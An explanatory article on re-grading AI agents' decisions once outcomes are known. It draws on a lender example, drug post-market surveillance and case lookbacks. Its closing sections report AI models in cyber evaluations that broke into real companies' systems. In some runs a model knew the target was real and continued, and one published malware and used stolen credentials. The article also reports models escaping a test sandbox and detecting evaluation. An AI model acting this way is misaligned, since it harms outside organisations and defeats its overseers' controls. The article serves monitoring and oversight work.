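# Re-grading AI agents' decisions after their outcomes are known

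## Why a decision may need a second grade

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little human input at each step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and process applications. Somebody usually grades an agent's decisions soon after it makes them, but the consequences of some decisions take months to appear. For example, it can take that long to see whether a borrower keeps repaying a loan or whether a change to a program holds up under heavy use. Re-grading means scoring a past decision again using later outcomes or knowledge. Drug regulators do something similar when they monitor a medicine after approving it, as do auditors when they re-examine accounts they have signed off.

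A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, with its stored transcript of reasoning, actions and results. The first grade is the score a decision gets before anyone knows its consequences, and the late verdict is the score it gets once people know them.

### What a first grade covers

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a run a "trial" and any logic that scores part of it a "grader". A grader can be code, a second AI model working from written criteria, or a human expert. Code is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it can mark down a valid solution that its author did not foresee. AI models handle open-ended work better, but their scores vary and engineers need to check them against human judgement. Human experts give the most trusted grades, but they are the slowest and most expensive graders.

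The first grade is based on what exists when the run ends. Anthropic defines the outcome of a trial as the final state of the environment, so if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for a reservation instead of relying on the report. This rule is sensible for testing, but it leaves out anything that happens later. In another of Anthropic's examples, a customer-service agent passes if it has verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, processed it and closed the ticket. The agent can pass all of these checks even if the refund later turns out to be part of a fraud.

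Some first grades are wrong because of a flaw in the grader, not because the outcome is still unknown. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the booking policy, even though this gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. A better grader could have caught that mistake immediately. But when an agent approves a loan, any grader can judge only whether the decision looked right on the information available that day, because it can't yet know whether the borrower will keep up repayments over the next year.

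### A lender's agent

In an invented example, a lender's agent handles 10,000 loan applications in one month, approving 6,000 and refusing 4,000. Human reviewers check the decisions at the time against the lender's policy and pass 97% of them. The lender then counts outcomes for 12 months after each decision, a period called the follow-up window. It expects 240 of the approved loans (4%) to default in that time, meaning that the borrower stops repaying, but 300 (5%) do.

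The reviewers failed 300 of the 10,000 decisions, and 300 loans defaulted, but the match is a coincidence. The failed decisions were not necessarily the ones that led to defaults, and some may have been refusals. A 97% pass rate is also compatible with a 5% default rate, because the reviewers checked whether each decision followed the policy on the evidence in the file, while the default rate measures how many borrowers later defaulted. If the policy treats overtime pay as permanent salary, for example, the agent and the reviewers will make the same mistake, and the pass rate will stay high while loans default.

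The lender never learns how the 4,000 applicants it refused would have done. Some of them would have repaid in full. ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) notes that a manager sees only the results of the chosen alternative and usually cannot see what a rejected one would have brought. Statisticians call outcomes "selective labels" when the decision determines which of them can be observed. The 300 defaults are therefore evidence only about approvals, and they would not show that an agent was far too strict with a certain kind of applicant.

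### Why the late verdict may differ

The most obvious reason for a different verdict is that the outcome is now known. The loan was open when the reviewers passed it and has since defaulted. The default changes what the lender knows about the loan, but it may not change how good the decision was. Accounting rules make a similar distinction for estimates. Under the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Accounting Policies, Changes in Accounting Estimates and Errors*, which governs how companies revise their published figures, an estimate that changes because of new information or developments is not an error in the earlier accounts. There is an error only if the company failed to use, or misused, reliable information that was available and reasonably obtainable at the time.

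A verdict can also change because new facts emerge about the old situation. Suppose the lender discovers in month seven that an applicant's payslip was forged. The forgery existed on the day of the approval, but the default had not yet happened. US auditors have a procedure for such discoveries in *AS 2905*, a standard from the PCAOB, the regulator that oversees the auditors of public companies. An auditor who learns something relevant after signing a report must find out whether the information is reliable and whether the facts existed at the date of the report. The auditor must act if both are true, the facts would have affected the report, and people still rely on the report and would care about the facts.

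The two accounting rules apply slightly different tests, and the difference matters for agents. The auditor's test is whether the fact existed, while the IASB's test for an error is whether the people preparing the accounts could reasonably have obtained it. A forged payslip always passes the auditor's test, but it counts against the agent only if the agent could have detected the forgery, for instance because it had a tool for comparing payslips with bank statements and did not use it. If no available check would have exposed the forgery, the lender should correct its record of the case without changing its assessment of the decision.

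The IASB also bars hindsight. In its example, a company correcting an old mistake in its liability for employees' sick leave must ignore the unusually severe influenza season that came the year after. A lender re-grading last year's approvals would likewise have to ignore this year's factory closures.

Finally, the standard may have changed since the decision was made. For example, the lender may have adopted a stricter limit on debt. A decision that violates only the new limit was not a mistake under the old one.

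### Decision and outcome come apart

Decision quality is how good a choice was, given what the decider could know at the time. Since it can diverge from the outcome, there are four combinations. The statistician Mark Otto, writing in Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), gives them names from the poker table and its surroundings, and each has a counterpart at the lender:

- **Deserved win** (good decision, good outcome). The agent approves an applicant with a verified, steady income and little debt, and she repays.
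- **Bad beat** (good decision, bad outcome). It approves an applicant with an equally strong file, who falls seriously ill in month five and defaults.
- **Dumb luck** (bad decision, good outcome). It misreads a yearly salary as a monthly one and approves a loan the applicant cannot afford, but he inherits money and repays.
- **Just deserts** (bad decision, bad outcome). It makes the same misreading for someone who inherits nothing, and the loan defaults.

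Otto considers dumb luck the most damaging of these, because the reward comes before anyone notices that the process was flawed. He wants good outcomes to get the same audit as bad ones. Some arithmetic shows how much an audit of failures alone can miss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a sound approval has a 4% chance of default and an unsound one 12%, and that 750 of the 6,000 approvals were unsound. That mixture would produce the 300 defaults:

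| | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound approvals | 5,040 | 210 | 5,250 |
| Unsound approvals | 660 | 90 | 750 |
| Total | 5,700 | 300 | 6,000 |

A lender that reviewed only the loans that defaulted would find 90 of the 750 unsound approvals. The other 660 are among the loans that did not default.

### One outcome and many outcomes

The same table shows why a single outcome is weak evidence. Before a loan's outcome is known, the chance that its approval was unsound is 750 in 6,000, or 12.5%. If the loan defaults, the chance rises to 90 in 300, or 30%, but it is still more than twice as likely that the agent decided well and the borrower had bad luck than that the approval was unsound. Repayment is even weaker evidence, lowering the chance from 12.5% to about 11.6%.

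Baron and Hershey (1988) explain in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that information available only after a decision has no direct bearing on the decision's quality. It can be indirectly relevant because an outcome may hint at what the decider knew, which is useful to a judge who has little other evidence. An outcome can also correct beliefs about probabilities, though only "within a sequence of similar decisions". Marking a decision down simply because it ended badly goes beyond these legitimate uses and is outcome bias. Experiments have found this bias even in people who had all the relevant information in front of them.

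An outcome can hint at what the decider knew, but that hint ought to matter less for agents than for people. A surgeon's private impressions are lost by the time anyone reviews the operation, whereas an agent's run leaves a transcript. A reviewer who can read which documents the agent opened has less need to guess from the result, though only to the extent that the transcript is complete and accurate. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes become more useful as evidence when deciders have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

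A sequence of decisions is useful because luck averages out. A small lender with 100 approved loans and a true default risk of 4% expects four defaults. If the loans are independent, it will still see five or more about 37% of the time by chance, so a 5% default rate is no reason to suspect anyone. Across thousands of loans, the random swings are smaller relative to the total, and the same one-point gap becomes hard to attribute to luck. A statistical test can measure how likely a gap that large would be by chance. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* explains that a single good decision doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but consistently better decisions lead to better outcomes on average.

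The total number of defaults is limited evidence about an agent's decisions for two reasons. First, loans are not independent draws. If one large employer closes, hundreds of borrowers may default for the same reason, and what looks like 300 pieces of evidence is closer to one. Otto makes a related point that a sound forecasting method will still lag for a while when the world shifts abruptly, and that a chart drawn afterwards makes the shift look easy to predict. Second, the total describes the agent's approvals as a group. Even if 300 defaults are certainly too many, the total does not identify which approvals were bad.

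### Three uses and three standards of proof

How certain a second grade needs to be depends on how someone plans to use it. A lender might use it to train the agent, to decide whether to keep the agent deployed, or to determine who is liable for a loss.

Training can work even when each verdict is quite uncertain, because it draws on many verdicts and random mistakes partly cancel. Engineers already work with modest evidence. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple test tasks drawn from real failures, and to turn user-reported failures into further tests. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes a method for agents that learn while in use, which can reject a learned hypothesis after as few as two negative trials, provided they outnumber the positive ones. But mistakes that are always in the same direction don't cancel. If the lender marked all 300 defaulted loans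 as mistakes, it would be wrong about 210 of them on the illustrative figures above, and the agent would learn to turn away sound applicants.

The lender can decide whether to keep the agent running without knowing which approvals were unsound, because that decision concerns the agent as a whole. But it needs to act before it has proof, because the agent will handle another 10,000 applications next month. Drug-safety specialists call a pattern in follow-up data a signal when it is strong enough to warrant investigation but not yet proof of harm. The EU's AI Act sets about the same threshold. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 26* requires an organisation using a high-risk AI system to suspend it, and to inform the provider and the authorities, once the organisation has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk. *Article 20* requires providers to correct,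 withdraw, disable or recall a system that they have "reason to consider" in breach of the Act.

*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the lender's agent would probably fall under these rules. But the rules fit the lender's problem imperfectly, because suspension depends on a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and 60 extra defaults are mainly a loss to the lender. A pattern of unjustified refusals would be closer to the kind of risk the Act covers, but nobody observes the outcomes of refusals. Article 26 is also not yet in force. It will apply to credit assessment systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

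Liability usually depends on a particular loss and requires more proof. In US civil cases the claimant must show that a claim is "more probably true than not true", in the words of the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove* (2024), jurors who cannot decide must conclude that the party has not proved its point, so the defendant wins a tie. In European product liability law, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although courts will presume a defect in some circumstances, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

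Suppose an investor has bought one of the 300 defaulted loans and sues over it. If the default is the only evidence, the chance that the approval was unsound is 30%, and the investor loses. With a transcript showing that the agent mistook a yearly salary for a monthly one, the investor could win. The same transcript would barely help the lender decide whether to switch the agent off, because an agent that made one such mistake in 6,000 approvals could still make better decisions than the people it replaced.

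## How medicines are followed up after approval, and what carries over to agents

Drug regulators share the lender's problem, because they have to decide whether a medicine can go on sale before they can know all its effects on patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases that decision mainly on clinical trials, in which researchers typically give some volunteers the medicine and the rest a dummy pill or another treatment. Three phases of trials normally come before approval, so the study of a medicine in ordinary use afterwards is called phase IV surveillance.

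### What trials before approval miss

Most trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Joseph Ross and his colleagues at Yale said that most pivotal trials (the ones on which an approval chiefly rests) involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, KQED reported. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and doctors could easily attribute a single case to something else.

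A six-month trial also can't show a harm that takes two years to develop. Harms that look like ordinary illness are hard to spot because they also occur without the drug. Some older patients have heart attacks whether or not they take a new drug, so no individual heart attack looks suspicious, and only a comparison between large groups can show that patients taking the drug have more of them.

Trials can also leave out the patients most at risk. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that the trials of rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, were designed in a way that gave few people with heart, stroke or kidney disease a chance to take the drug. Yet among older people in Western Australia who received arthritis medicines in 2000, 68.8% also had prescriptions for cardiovascular disease. A lender makes the same mistake if it pilots an agent on salaried applicants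 and then lets the agent assess self-employed ones.

### From a report to a withdrawal

Phase IV surveillance often begins with a spontaneous report, which a doctor or patient sends to the authorities when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* gives an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and says that reporting systems are poor at detecting delayed harms and events that are common even without the medicine.

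A popular drug attracts more reports, so regulators can't simply compare the number of reports on each drug. One solution is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports that name a particular harm, divided by the share of reports on all other drugs that name it. Suppose that 30 of the 200 reports on one drug mention liver failure, as do 50 of the 1,000 reports on all other drugs. The shares are 15% and 5%, so the ratio is 3.

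The ratio compares shares of reports and doesn't account for how many people took the drug, so a ratio of 3 does not mean that the drug triples the risk of liver failure. Thirty cases among 10,000 users would be 0.3%, and thirty among a million would be 0.003%, but the ratio is 3 either way. The ratio can also change without any change in risk. If another 400 users reported nausea, liver failure would account for 30 of 600 reports, or 5%, and the ratio would fall to 1. News coverage can raise it by prompting people to report a harm they would otherwise have ignored. A high ratio is therefore a signal, and investigators need other data to find out how often the harm occurs.

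They can get those data through active surveillance, which means searching the health records of everyone who took the drug, including people who never reported anything. The FDA's Sentinel system does this on a large scale. Insurers and health-care organisations hold their records in a common format, run the FDA's query on them and send back summary results, so patients' files stay where they are. An analyst can then compare heart attack rates between people who started one painkiller and people who started another. But doctors chose who took which drug, and if they prefer one drug for frail patients, that drug will look more dangerous than it is.

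The FDA can also require the manufacturer to run a new study. Such requirements are routine: *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 had at least one when they first went on sale. If the evidence of harm holds up, the FDA can issue a public warning, change the label that tells doctors how to use the drug, or restrict who receives it. The most prominent label warning appears in a box. Withdrawal is rarer. In Canada, 22 of the 528 drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%) later left the market, according to *How safe are new drugs?*

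### How often follow-up changes the verdict

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications up to February 2017, for a median follow-up of 11.7 years. At least one of these events affected 71 of the medicines (32%), and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and only 3 withdrawals, so follow-up usually changed how doctors used a medicine and seldom removed it from the market. A lender might likewise respond to bad late verdicts on an agent's decisions by sending applicants with overtime pay to a human reviewer and keeping the agent for everyone else.

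The 32% is not an error rate for the FDA, because some of those harms were probably undetectable at approval and, by the test in the previous section, would not count against the original decision. The other 68% are not necessarily safe, since an event is counted only if somebody notices a problem and the FDA or the manufacturer acts on it.

Some facts the FDA knew at approval predicted later safety problems. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among medicines approved close to the regulatory deadline, but less than half as frequent among those reviewed in under 200 days. This may be because reviewers finish clear cases early and take until the deadline on unclear ones. If agents' decisions show a similar pattern, the lender should follow up borderline approvals most closely.

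The evidence is mixed on whether more powerful surveillance finds problems sooner. In *Postmarket Drug Safety-Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) compared medicines approved before and after a 2007 law expanded the FDA's powers to monitor drugs and demand studies. Of 560 medicines approved from 2001 through 2019, 130 (23.2%) had a safety action by the end of 2024. Among those that had one within five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. But when the researchers compared all the medicines and adjusted for their characteristics, they found no statistically significant difference in that time.

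### Rofecoxib

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx. Its main attraction was that it was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The studies submitted by then included about 5,000 patients who had taken the drug and showed no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004).

The first strong warning about rofecoxib and heart attacks came from the VIGOR trial, which was designed to compare stomach damage. In the trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib caused less stomach damage, but 0.5% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those taking naproxen, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports. The FDA received the results in June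 2000.

Rofecoxib might have been causing heart attacks, or naproxen might have been preventing them, as aspirin does. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that VIGOR's investigators suggested naproxen was protective. A placebo group would have helped settle the matter, but Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, told the US Senate on the FDA's behalf that it would have meant leaving patients in pain. The uncertainty mattered for deciding whether rofecoxib was dangerous in itself, but under either explanation the extra heart attacks were a reason to worry about choosing it over naproxen.

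The FDA added the findings to the label in April 2002, 22 months after receiving them. David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, told the same Senate hearing that this response was far too weak. In Graham (2004), *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, he claimed that the new label had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He was also studying patient records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health-care organisation. The FDA first funded this study in August 2001, and three years later Graham presented results showing a higher cardiovascular risk at the 50 mg dose.

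By then a placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe was close to an answer. It was testing whether rofecoxib could stop growths in the bowel from coming back, and 2,586 people took either 25 mg of the drug or a placebo. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported confirmed clot-related events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92. At those rates, a six-month trial with 500 people in each group would average about four events on rofecoxib and two on placebo, a gap that chance could easily produce.

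Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide on 30 September 2004 without an order from the FDA. More than 80 million people had taken the drug by then.

The first report of APPROVe, by Bresalier and colleagues, said that the extra risk became apparent after 18 months, which might suggest that shorter courses were safe. The journal later published a correction, and its statistical consultant said that the data could not support that conclusion (NEJM Clinician, 2006). The investigators also tried to follow patients for at least a year after treatment stopped. In the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the relative risk did not change substantially over time, and the data were compatible with an early increase that continued for a year after the last dose. Event rates had been similar in the first 18 months, but there were so few events that this was weak evidence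 of safety.

Combining trials might have revealed the problem earlier. Ross and colleagues, whose later work includes both counts of safety events above, pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials covering 20,152 people. According to HealthDay, they concluded that the risk was visible nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. Merck told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", and all of its authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company. They also had the benefit of hindsight, since they knew which harm to look for. Still, pooling is a sensible precaution when several small studies each have too few events to be convincing, provided that analysts allow for false alarms from repeated testing of the data.

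### Selling first and confirming later

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness before trials have confirmed that it helps patients. The approval is based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, doctors can see within months whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, but it may take years to learn whether patients live longer. The company must run a confirmatory trial while doctors are already prescribing the drug. If the trial succeeds, the FDA grants full approval, and if it fails, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

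*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports what happened to 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By the time of the study, the FDA had converted 33 of the approvals to regular approval, 11 of the drugs had left the market, and 8 were still unresolved. An approval can stay unresolved even when the company's trial is on schedule, because some cancers progress slowly. Meanwhile, patients are taking a drug whose benefit nobody has confirmed, and the company has less reason to hurry because it can already sell the drug.

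The same researchers also found a later safety action for 36 of the 52 drugs, or 69%. They counted ordinary additions to the label's list of warnings, so this figure is not comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32%. Within their broader group of medicines, Downing and colleagues found that safety events were 2.2 times as frequent after accelerated approval. One likely reason is that less evidence is available at approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that faster approval routes often rely on fewer and shorter trials.

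A lender that deploys an agent because reviewers pass 97% of its decisions is giving it something like accelerated approval, with the pass rate as a surrogate for repayment. The lender could also copy the confirmatory trial by writing down, before deployment, which later result would confirm the choice to deploy, when that result is due, and what will happen if it doesn't arrive.

### Proposals to do the same for AI

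Medicine is the natural place to try phase IV surveillance for AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) uses a plan for AI medical devices that Higgins and Madai proposed in 2020. The plan runs from concept through development and launch to maintenance. Randomised trials take place at launch, and surveillance studies continue during maintenance because patients and medical practice change.

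Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, also end their plan with monitoring after deployment. Most of them work for Google, which develops AI for health. They think that waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough, and they would ideally track patients' health outcomes as well as the AI's answers. They compare this monitoring to a hospital's continuing review of its doctors and to quality checks on imaging equipment, rather than to drug surveillance. The doctor is the better comparison for a general-purpose AI model, because the model may have thousands of uses, while a drug has a short list of approved uses that researchers can test separately.

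The objections to this kind of monitoring are mostly practical. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), prepared for NIST, the US standards agency, collects many of them from 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants. Participants complained about the cost, and some said it might lead companies not to monitor at all. Others worried that reading system logs would invade users' privacy. Another objection is that AI standards go out of date too quickly to be worth much. According to one paper in the NIST review, a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into rules, but a weaker one against recording decisions and checking their outcomes, which a lender can do whichever model it uses.

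According to the same NIST document, the field agrees that monitoring is needed but not on how to do it. Participants were unsure what to measure, how often to measure it, who should be responsible and what to do when something looks wrong. The correct answers needed to check an AI system's output often arrive late, cost a lot to obtain or never appear. AI incident reporting resembles spontaneous reporting in medicine, except that it has no central body to receive reports and depends heavily on what reaches the news. The document reflects expert opinion in the first half of 2025, and does not show how many companies monitor their systems or how well they do it.

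### Where the comparison with medicines holds

In the lender's case, one version of the agent corresponds to a medicine, each applicant to a patient, and a default caused by an unsound approval to a side effect. The lender starts with much better records than a drug regulator because it has a transcript of every decision. It can divide 300 defaults by 6,000 approvals, so it doesn't need a proportional reporting ratio. Someone still has to connect each transcript to the borrower's payments a year later. The ratio would be more useful to a company that sells the agent to many lenders and receives their complaints without knowing how many decisions the agent made. That company may have trouble getting better data, because contracts and privacy law can prevent its customers from sharing their logs.

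Agents also change much faster than drugs. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as it was in 1999, so a heart attack in the first year was evidence about the pills on sale in the fifth. If an agent's developer releases a new version every few months, the version that approved January's loans may be replaced well before their 12-month follow-up ends. Whether the late verdicts apply to the new version depends on what caused the mistakes. The new version will probably repeat an error that comes from the lender's policy on overtime pay, but it may not misread salaries as the old one did. The lender can find out by giving the new version the old applications. It should also keep following the old loans after retiring the version that approved them, just as the APPROVe investigators kept following patients who had stopped taking rofecoxib.

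Mistakes also spread differently in agents than in medicines. Every rofecoxib pill contained the same molecule, but people's bodies differ, so only a small proportion of patients had heart attacks. Copies of an agent share a model and instructions, and they often read nearly identical documents. If the agent misreads one large employer's payslips, it may do so for every employee who applies, and the damage can build up before the first loan defaults. But shared faults are easier to trace. Once a reviewer finds the misreading in one transcript, the lender can search for every other application with the same kind of payslip, whereas a doctor cannot find a drug's other victims by studying one heart attack. The search should not rely on a single rerun of each case, because an agent can give different results on the same task.

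An agent can also change the conditions in which it works. Loan applicants may learn which documents it accepts and start forging them, and staff may check its decisions less carefully after months without a problem. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect people to keep changing how they use health AI as they gain experience. Most drugs have no such effect, although antibiotics become less effective as bacteria develop resistance. A lender can therefore find that last year's approvals were sound and still have a problem with this year's, even if the agent hasn't changed.

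The comparison with drugs is weakest on the effects of being observed. A pill's chemistry is the same whether or not anyone is studying it, but Rao and colleagues note that some AI models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. People in drug trials might also behave differently if they knew who was receiving the drug. In APPROVe, neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was taking rofecoxib, and neither did the outside committee that judged possible cardiovascular events. A lender could similarly choose ordinary runs for review at random after they finish, and hide from reviewers which version of the agent made each decision. Late outcomes provide a further check, because whether a borrower repays doesn't depend on how convincingly the agent explains its decision to a reviewer.

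The control group may be the most useful idea for the lender to adopt. When defaults rise from an expected 4% to 5%, the lender can't tell whether the agent or the economy caused the increase. It could randomly send half of its applications to the agent and half to its human staff, so that both groups of borrowers face the same economic conditions. This would be far easier than running a drug trial, but it would still take time. With 3,000 approvals in each group, default rates of 5% and 4% would be only moderately strong evidence of a real difference, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. With 6,000 in each group, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time.

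## Lookbacks: reopening past cases after a fault is found

A lookback is a review of a defined set of past cases, which an organisation starts because it has learned of a fault. The reviewers already know roughly what went wrong and want to find everyone it affected. A control group can show the lender that its agent's loans default more often than its staff's loans, but identifying the applicants whom the agent treated wrongly requires going back through the old cases.

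In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each searched large numbers of old runs for misbehavior by their agents, such as entering other people's computer systems without permission. Both companies found incidents they had missed at the time, though Anthropic overlooked one in its first search.

### The steps of a lookback

Suppose a refused applicant complains to the lender, and an employee sees from the transcript that the agent read her weekly wage as a monthly one, putting her income at less than a quarter of the true figure. This discovery triggers the lookback. A single misreading might be a fluke, but copies of an agent tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so there are probably more like it.

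The lender then has to define the affected set, meaning every case the fault could have influenced. A reasonable set is every application with a weekly payslip since the lender first used this version of the agent. It should include approvals, because the agent may have offered some of those borrowers less than they could afford. Checking only people who work for the same employer as the woman who complained would miss everyone else on a weekly wage, while reopening all 10,000 applications would mostly mean reviewing people with monthly salaries.

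Next, the lender chooses between searching the whole set and reading a random sample. A sample is enough to estimate how common the misreading is, but only a full search can find everyone it harmed. A full search of a large set is usually automated, with a program or a second AI model checking every case and flagging the suspicious ones. Here it could compare the wage on each payslip with the income the agent wrote down. People then read the flagged cases to confirm or reject them. They should also read some of the cases it didn't flag, to estimate how many misreadings it missed.

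Suppose 600 of the 10,000 applications include a weekly payslip, the screen flags 180 of them, and reviewers confirm 150 misreadings. The agent refused 100 of those 150 applicants. When the lender recalculates with the correct incomes, 70 of the refusals become approvals and 30 remain refusals. Notifying the 70 is most urgent, because they may be paying more to borrow elsewhere. The remedy could be a new offer, a corrected credit record or compensation. The lender also has to fix the agent before using it on the reopened applications, or the agent will repeat the mistake.

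A lookback can find these 70 refusals because the mistake is visible in the file, whereas counting defaults would never have revealed them. So lookbacks are one of the few ways to check refusals, although they work only for faults that somebody has already noticed.

### Benefit claims and foreclosures

Governments and companies were running lookbacks long before AI agents existed. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming benefits. In many cases the system made fraud findings without human involvement, and the agency demanded the money back with heavy penalties. When the state later re-examined these findings, it reversed most of them. By then the agency had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds.

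The agency could easily have caught a fault this common early by checking a small random sample of its findings. Even if only half of the findings had been wrong, a sample of 20 would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing no mistakes. The full review was still necessary to clear every claimant the agency had falsely accused, because a sample would have covered only some of them.

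The Independent Foreclosure Review shows how a full search can fail. In 2011, US banking regulators ordered large mortgage companies to hire outside consultants to re-examine foreclosure cases from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who had lost money through the companies' errors. The consultants went through the files one at a time and charged well over $1 billion. In January 2013 the regulators ended the review for most of the companies and replaced it with cash payments to more than four million borrowers. The payments ranged from a few hundred dollars to $125,000, depending on broad categories such as how far the foreclosure had gone. A borrower could therefore receive money even if no one had decided whether the company had made a mistake in that case.

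Paying by category probably got money to people sooner than finishing the review would have. But it was bound to pay some borrowers whom the companies had treated properly and to underpay some who had lost a great deal. It also left the companies without a list of the wrong decisions, and a lender would need that list to correct its agent. Automated screening makes a full search much cheaper than it was for the consultants, if the records are complete enough for a program to read.

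### Anthropic's review of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to conduct a lookback to find out whether its own model, Claude, had done anything similar. It published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

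Anthropic looked at tests of hacking ability in which Claude tries to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. But some of the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, and neither company knew. Anthropic defined the affected set as the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

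It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. It attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Claude used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third,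 an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, concluded late in the run that its target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had detected anything. A system that waited for complaints, as drug regulators do with spontaneous reports, would have missed both cases. Anthropic's routine checks had missed them too. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

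### Why a sample would probably have found nothing

Suppose Anthropic had drawn 3,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, and reviewers had read every one without making a mistake. Each of the six affected runs would have had a 2.1% chance of being in the sample, so the reviewers would have had only about a 12% chance of finding any of them (1 − 0.979⁶).

The chance of finding an affected run rises slowly with sample size. The reviewers would have needed about 15,400 runs for an even chance of catching at least one, and about 55,000 for a 95% chance. On average, a sample of 55,000 would have included runs from fewer than two of the three incidents. Anthropic would have needed about 137,000 runs, nearly the whole set, for a 95% chance of including at least one from each incident.

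A clean sample would also have been easy to misread, because many affected runs can remain outside it. If reviewers find nothing in 3,000 runs, they can be fairly confident that no more than about one run in 1,000 has the problem. In Anthropic's set, that rate would still mean 141 affected runs.

Samples work much better on common faults than on rare ones. In the earlier illustration, 750 of the lender's 6,000 approvals were unsound. A random sample of 200 would contain about 25 of them, enough to show that the true share is probably between 8% and 17%. The lender could learn that it had a serious problem from a few days' reading. Because a sample is quick, it makes sense to start with one, and to go on to a full search if missing even one case would be serious or if the lender owes something to each person affected.

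### The incident that the first search missed

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. The first review should have found it, but The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that it went undetected until August.

The mistake was apparently in defining the affected set, not in reading a transcript. To publish quickly, Anthropic had used AI agents for the search, and they missed a group of runs that also had internet access. The company found this group while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The outside investigation was therefore useful before it started, because preparing for it made Anthropic recheck its records. The fourth incident brought the total to seven affected runs.

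Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking tests. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. People could not have done this review unaided, because at ten minutes a transcript it would have taken one person more than 750 working years.

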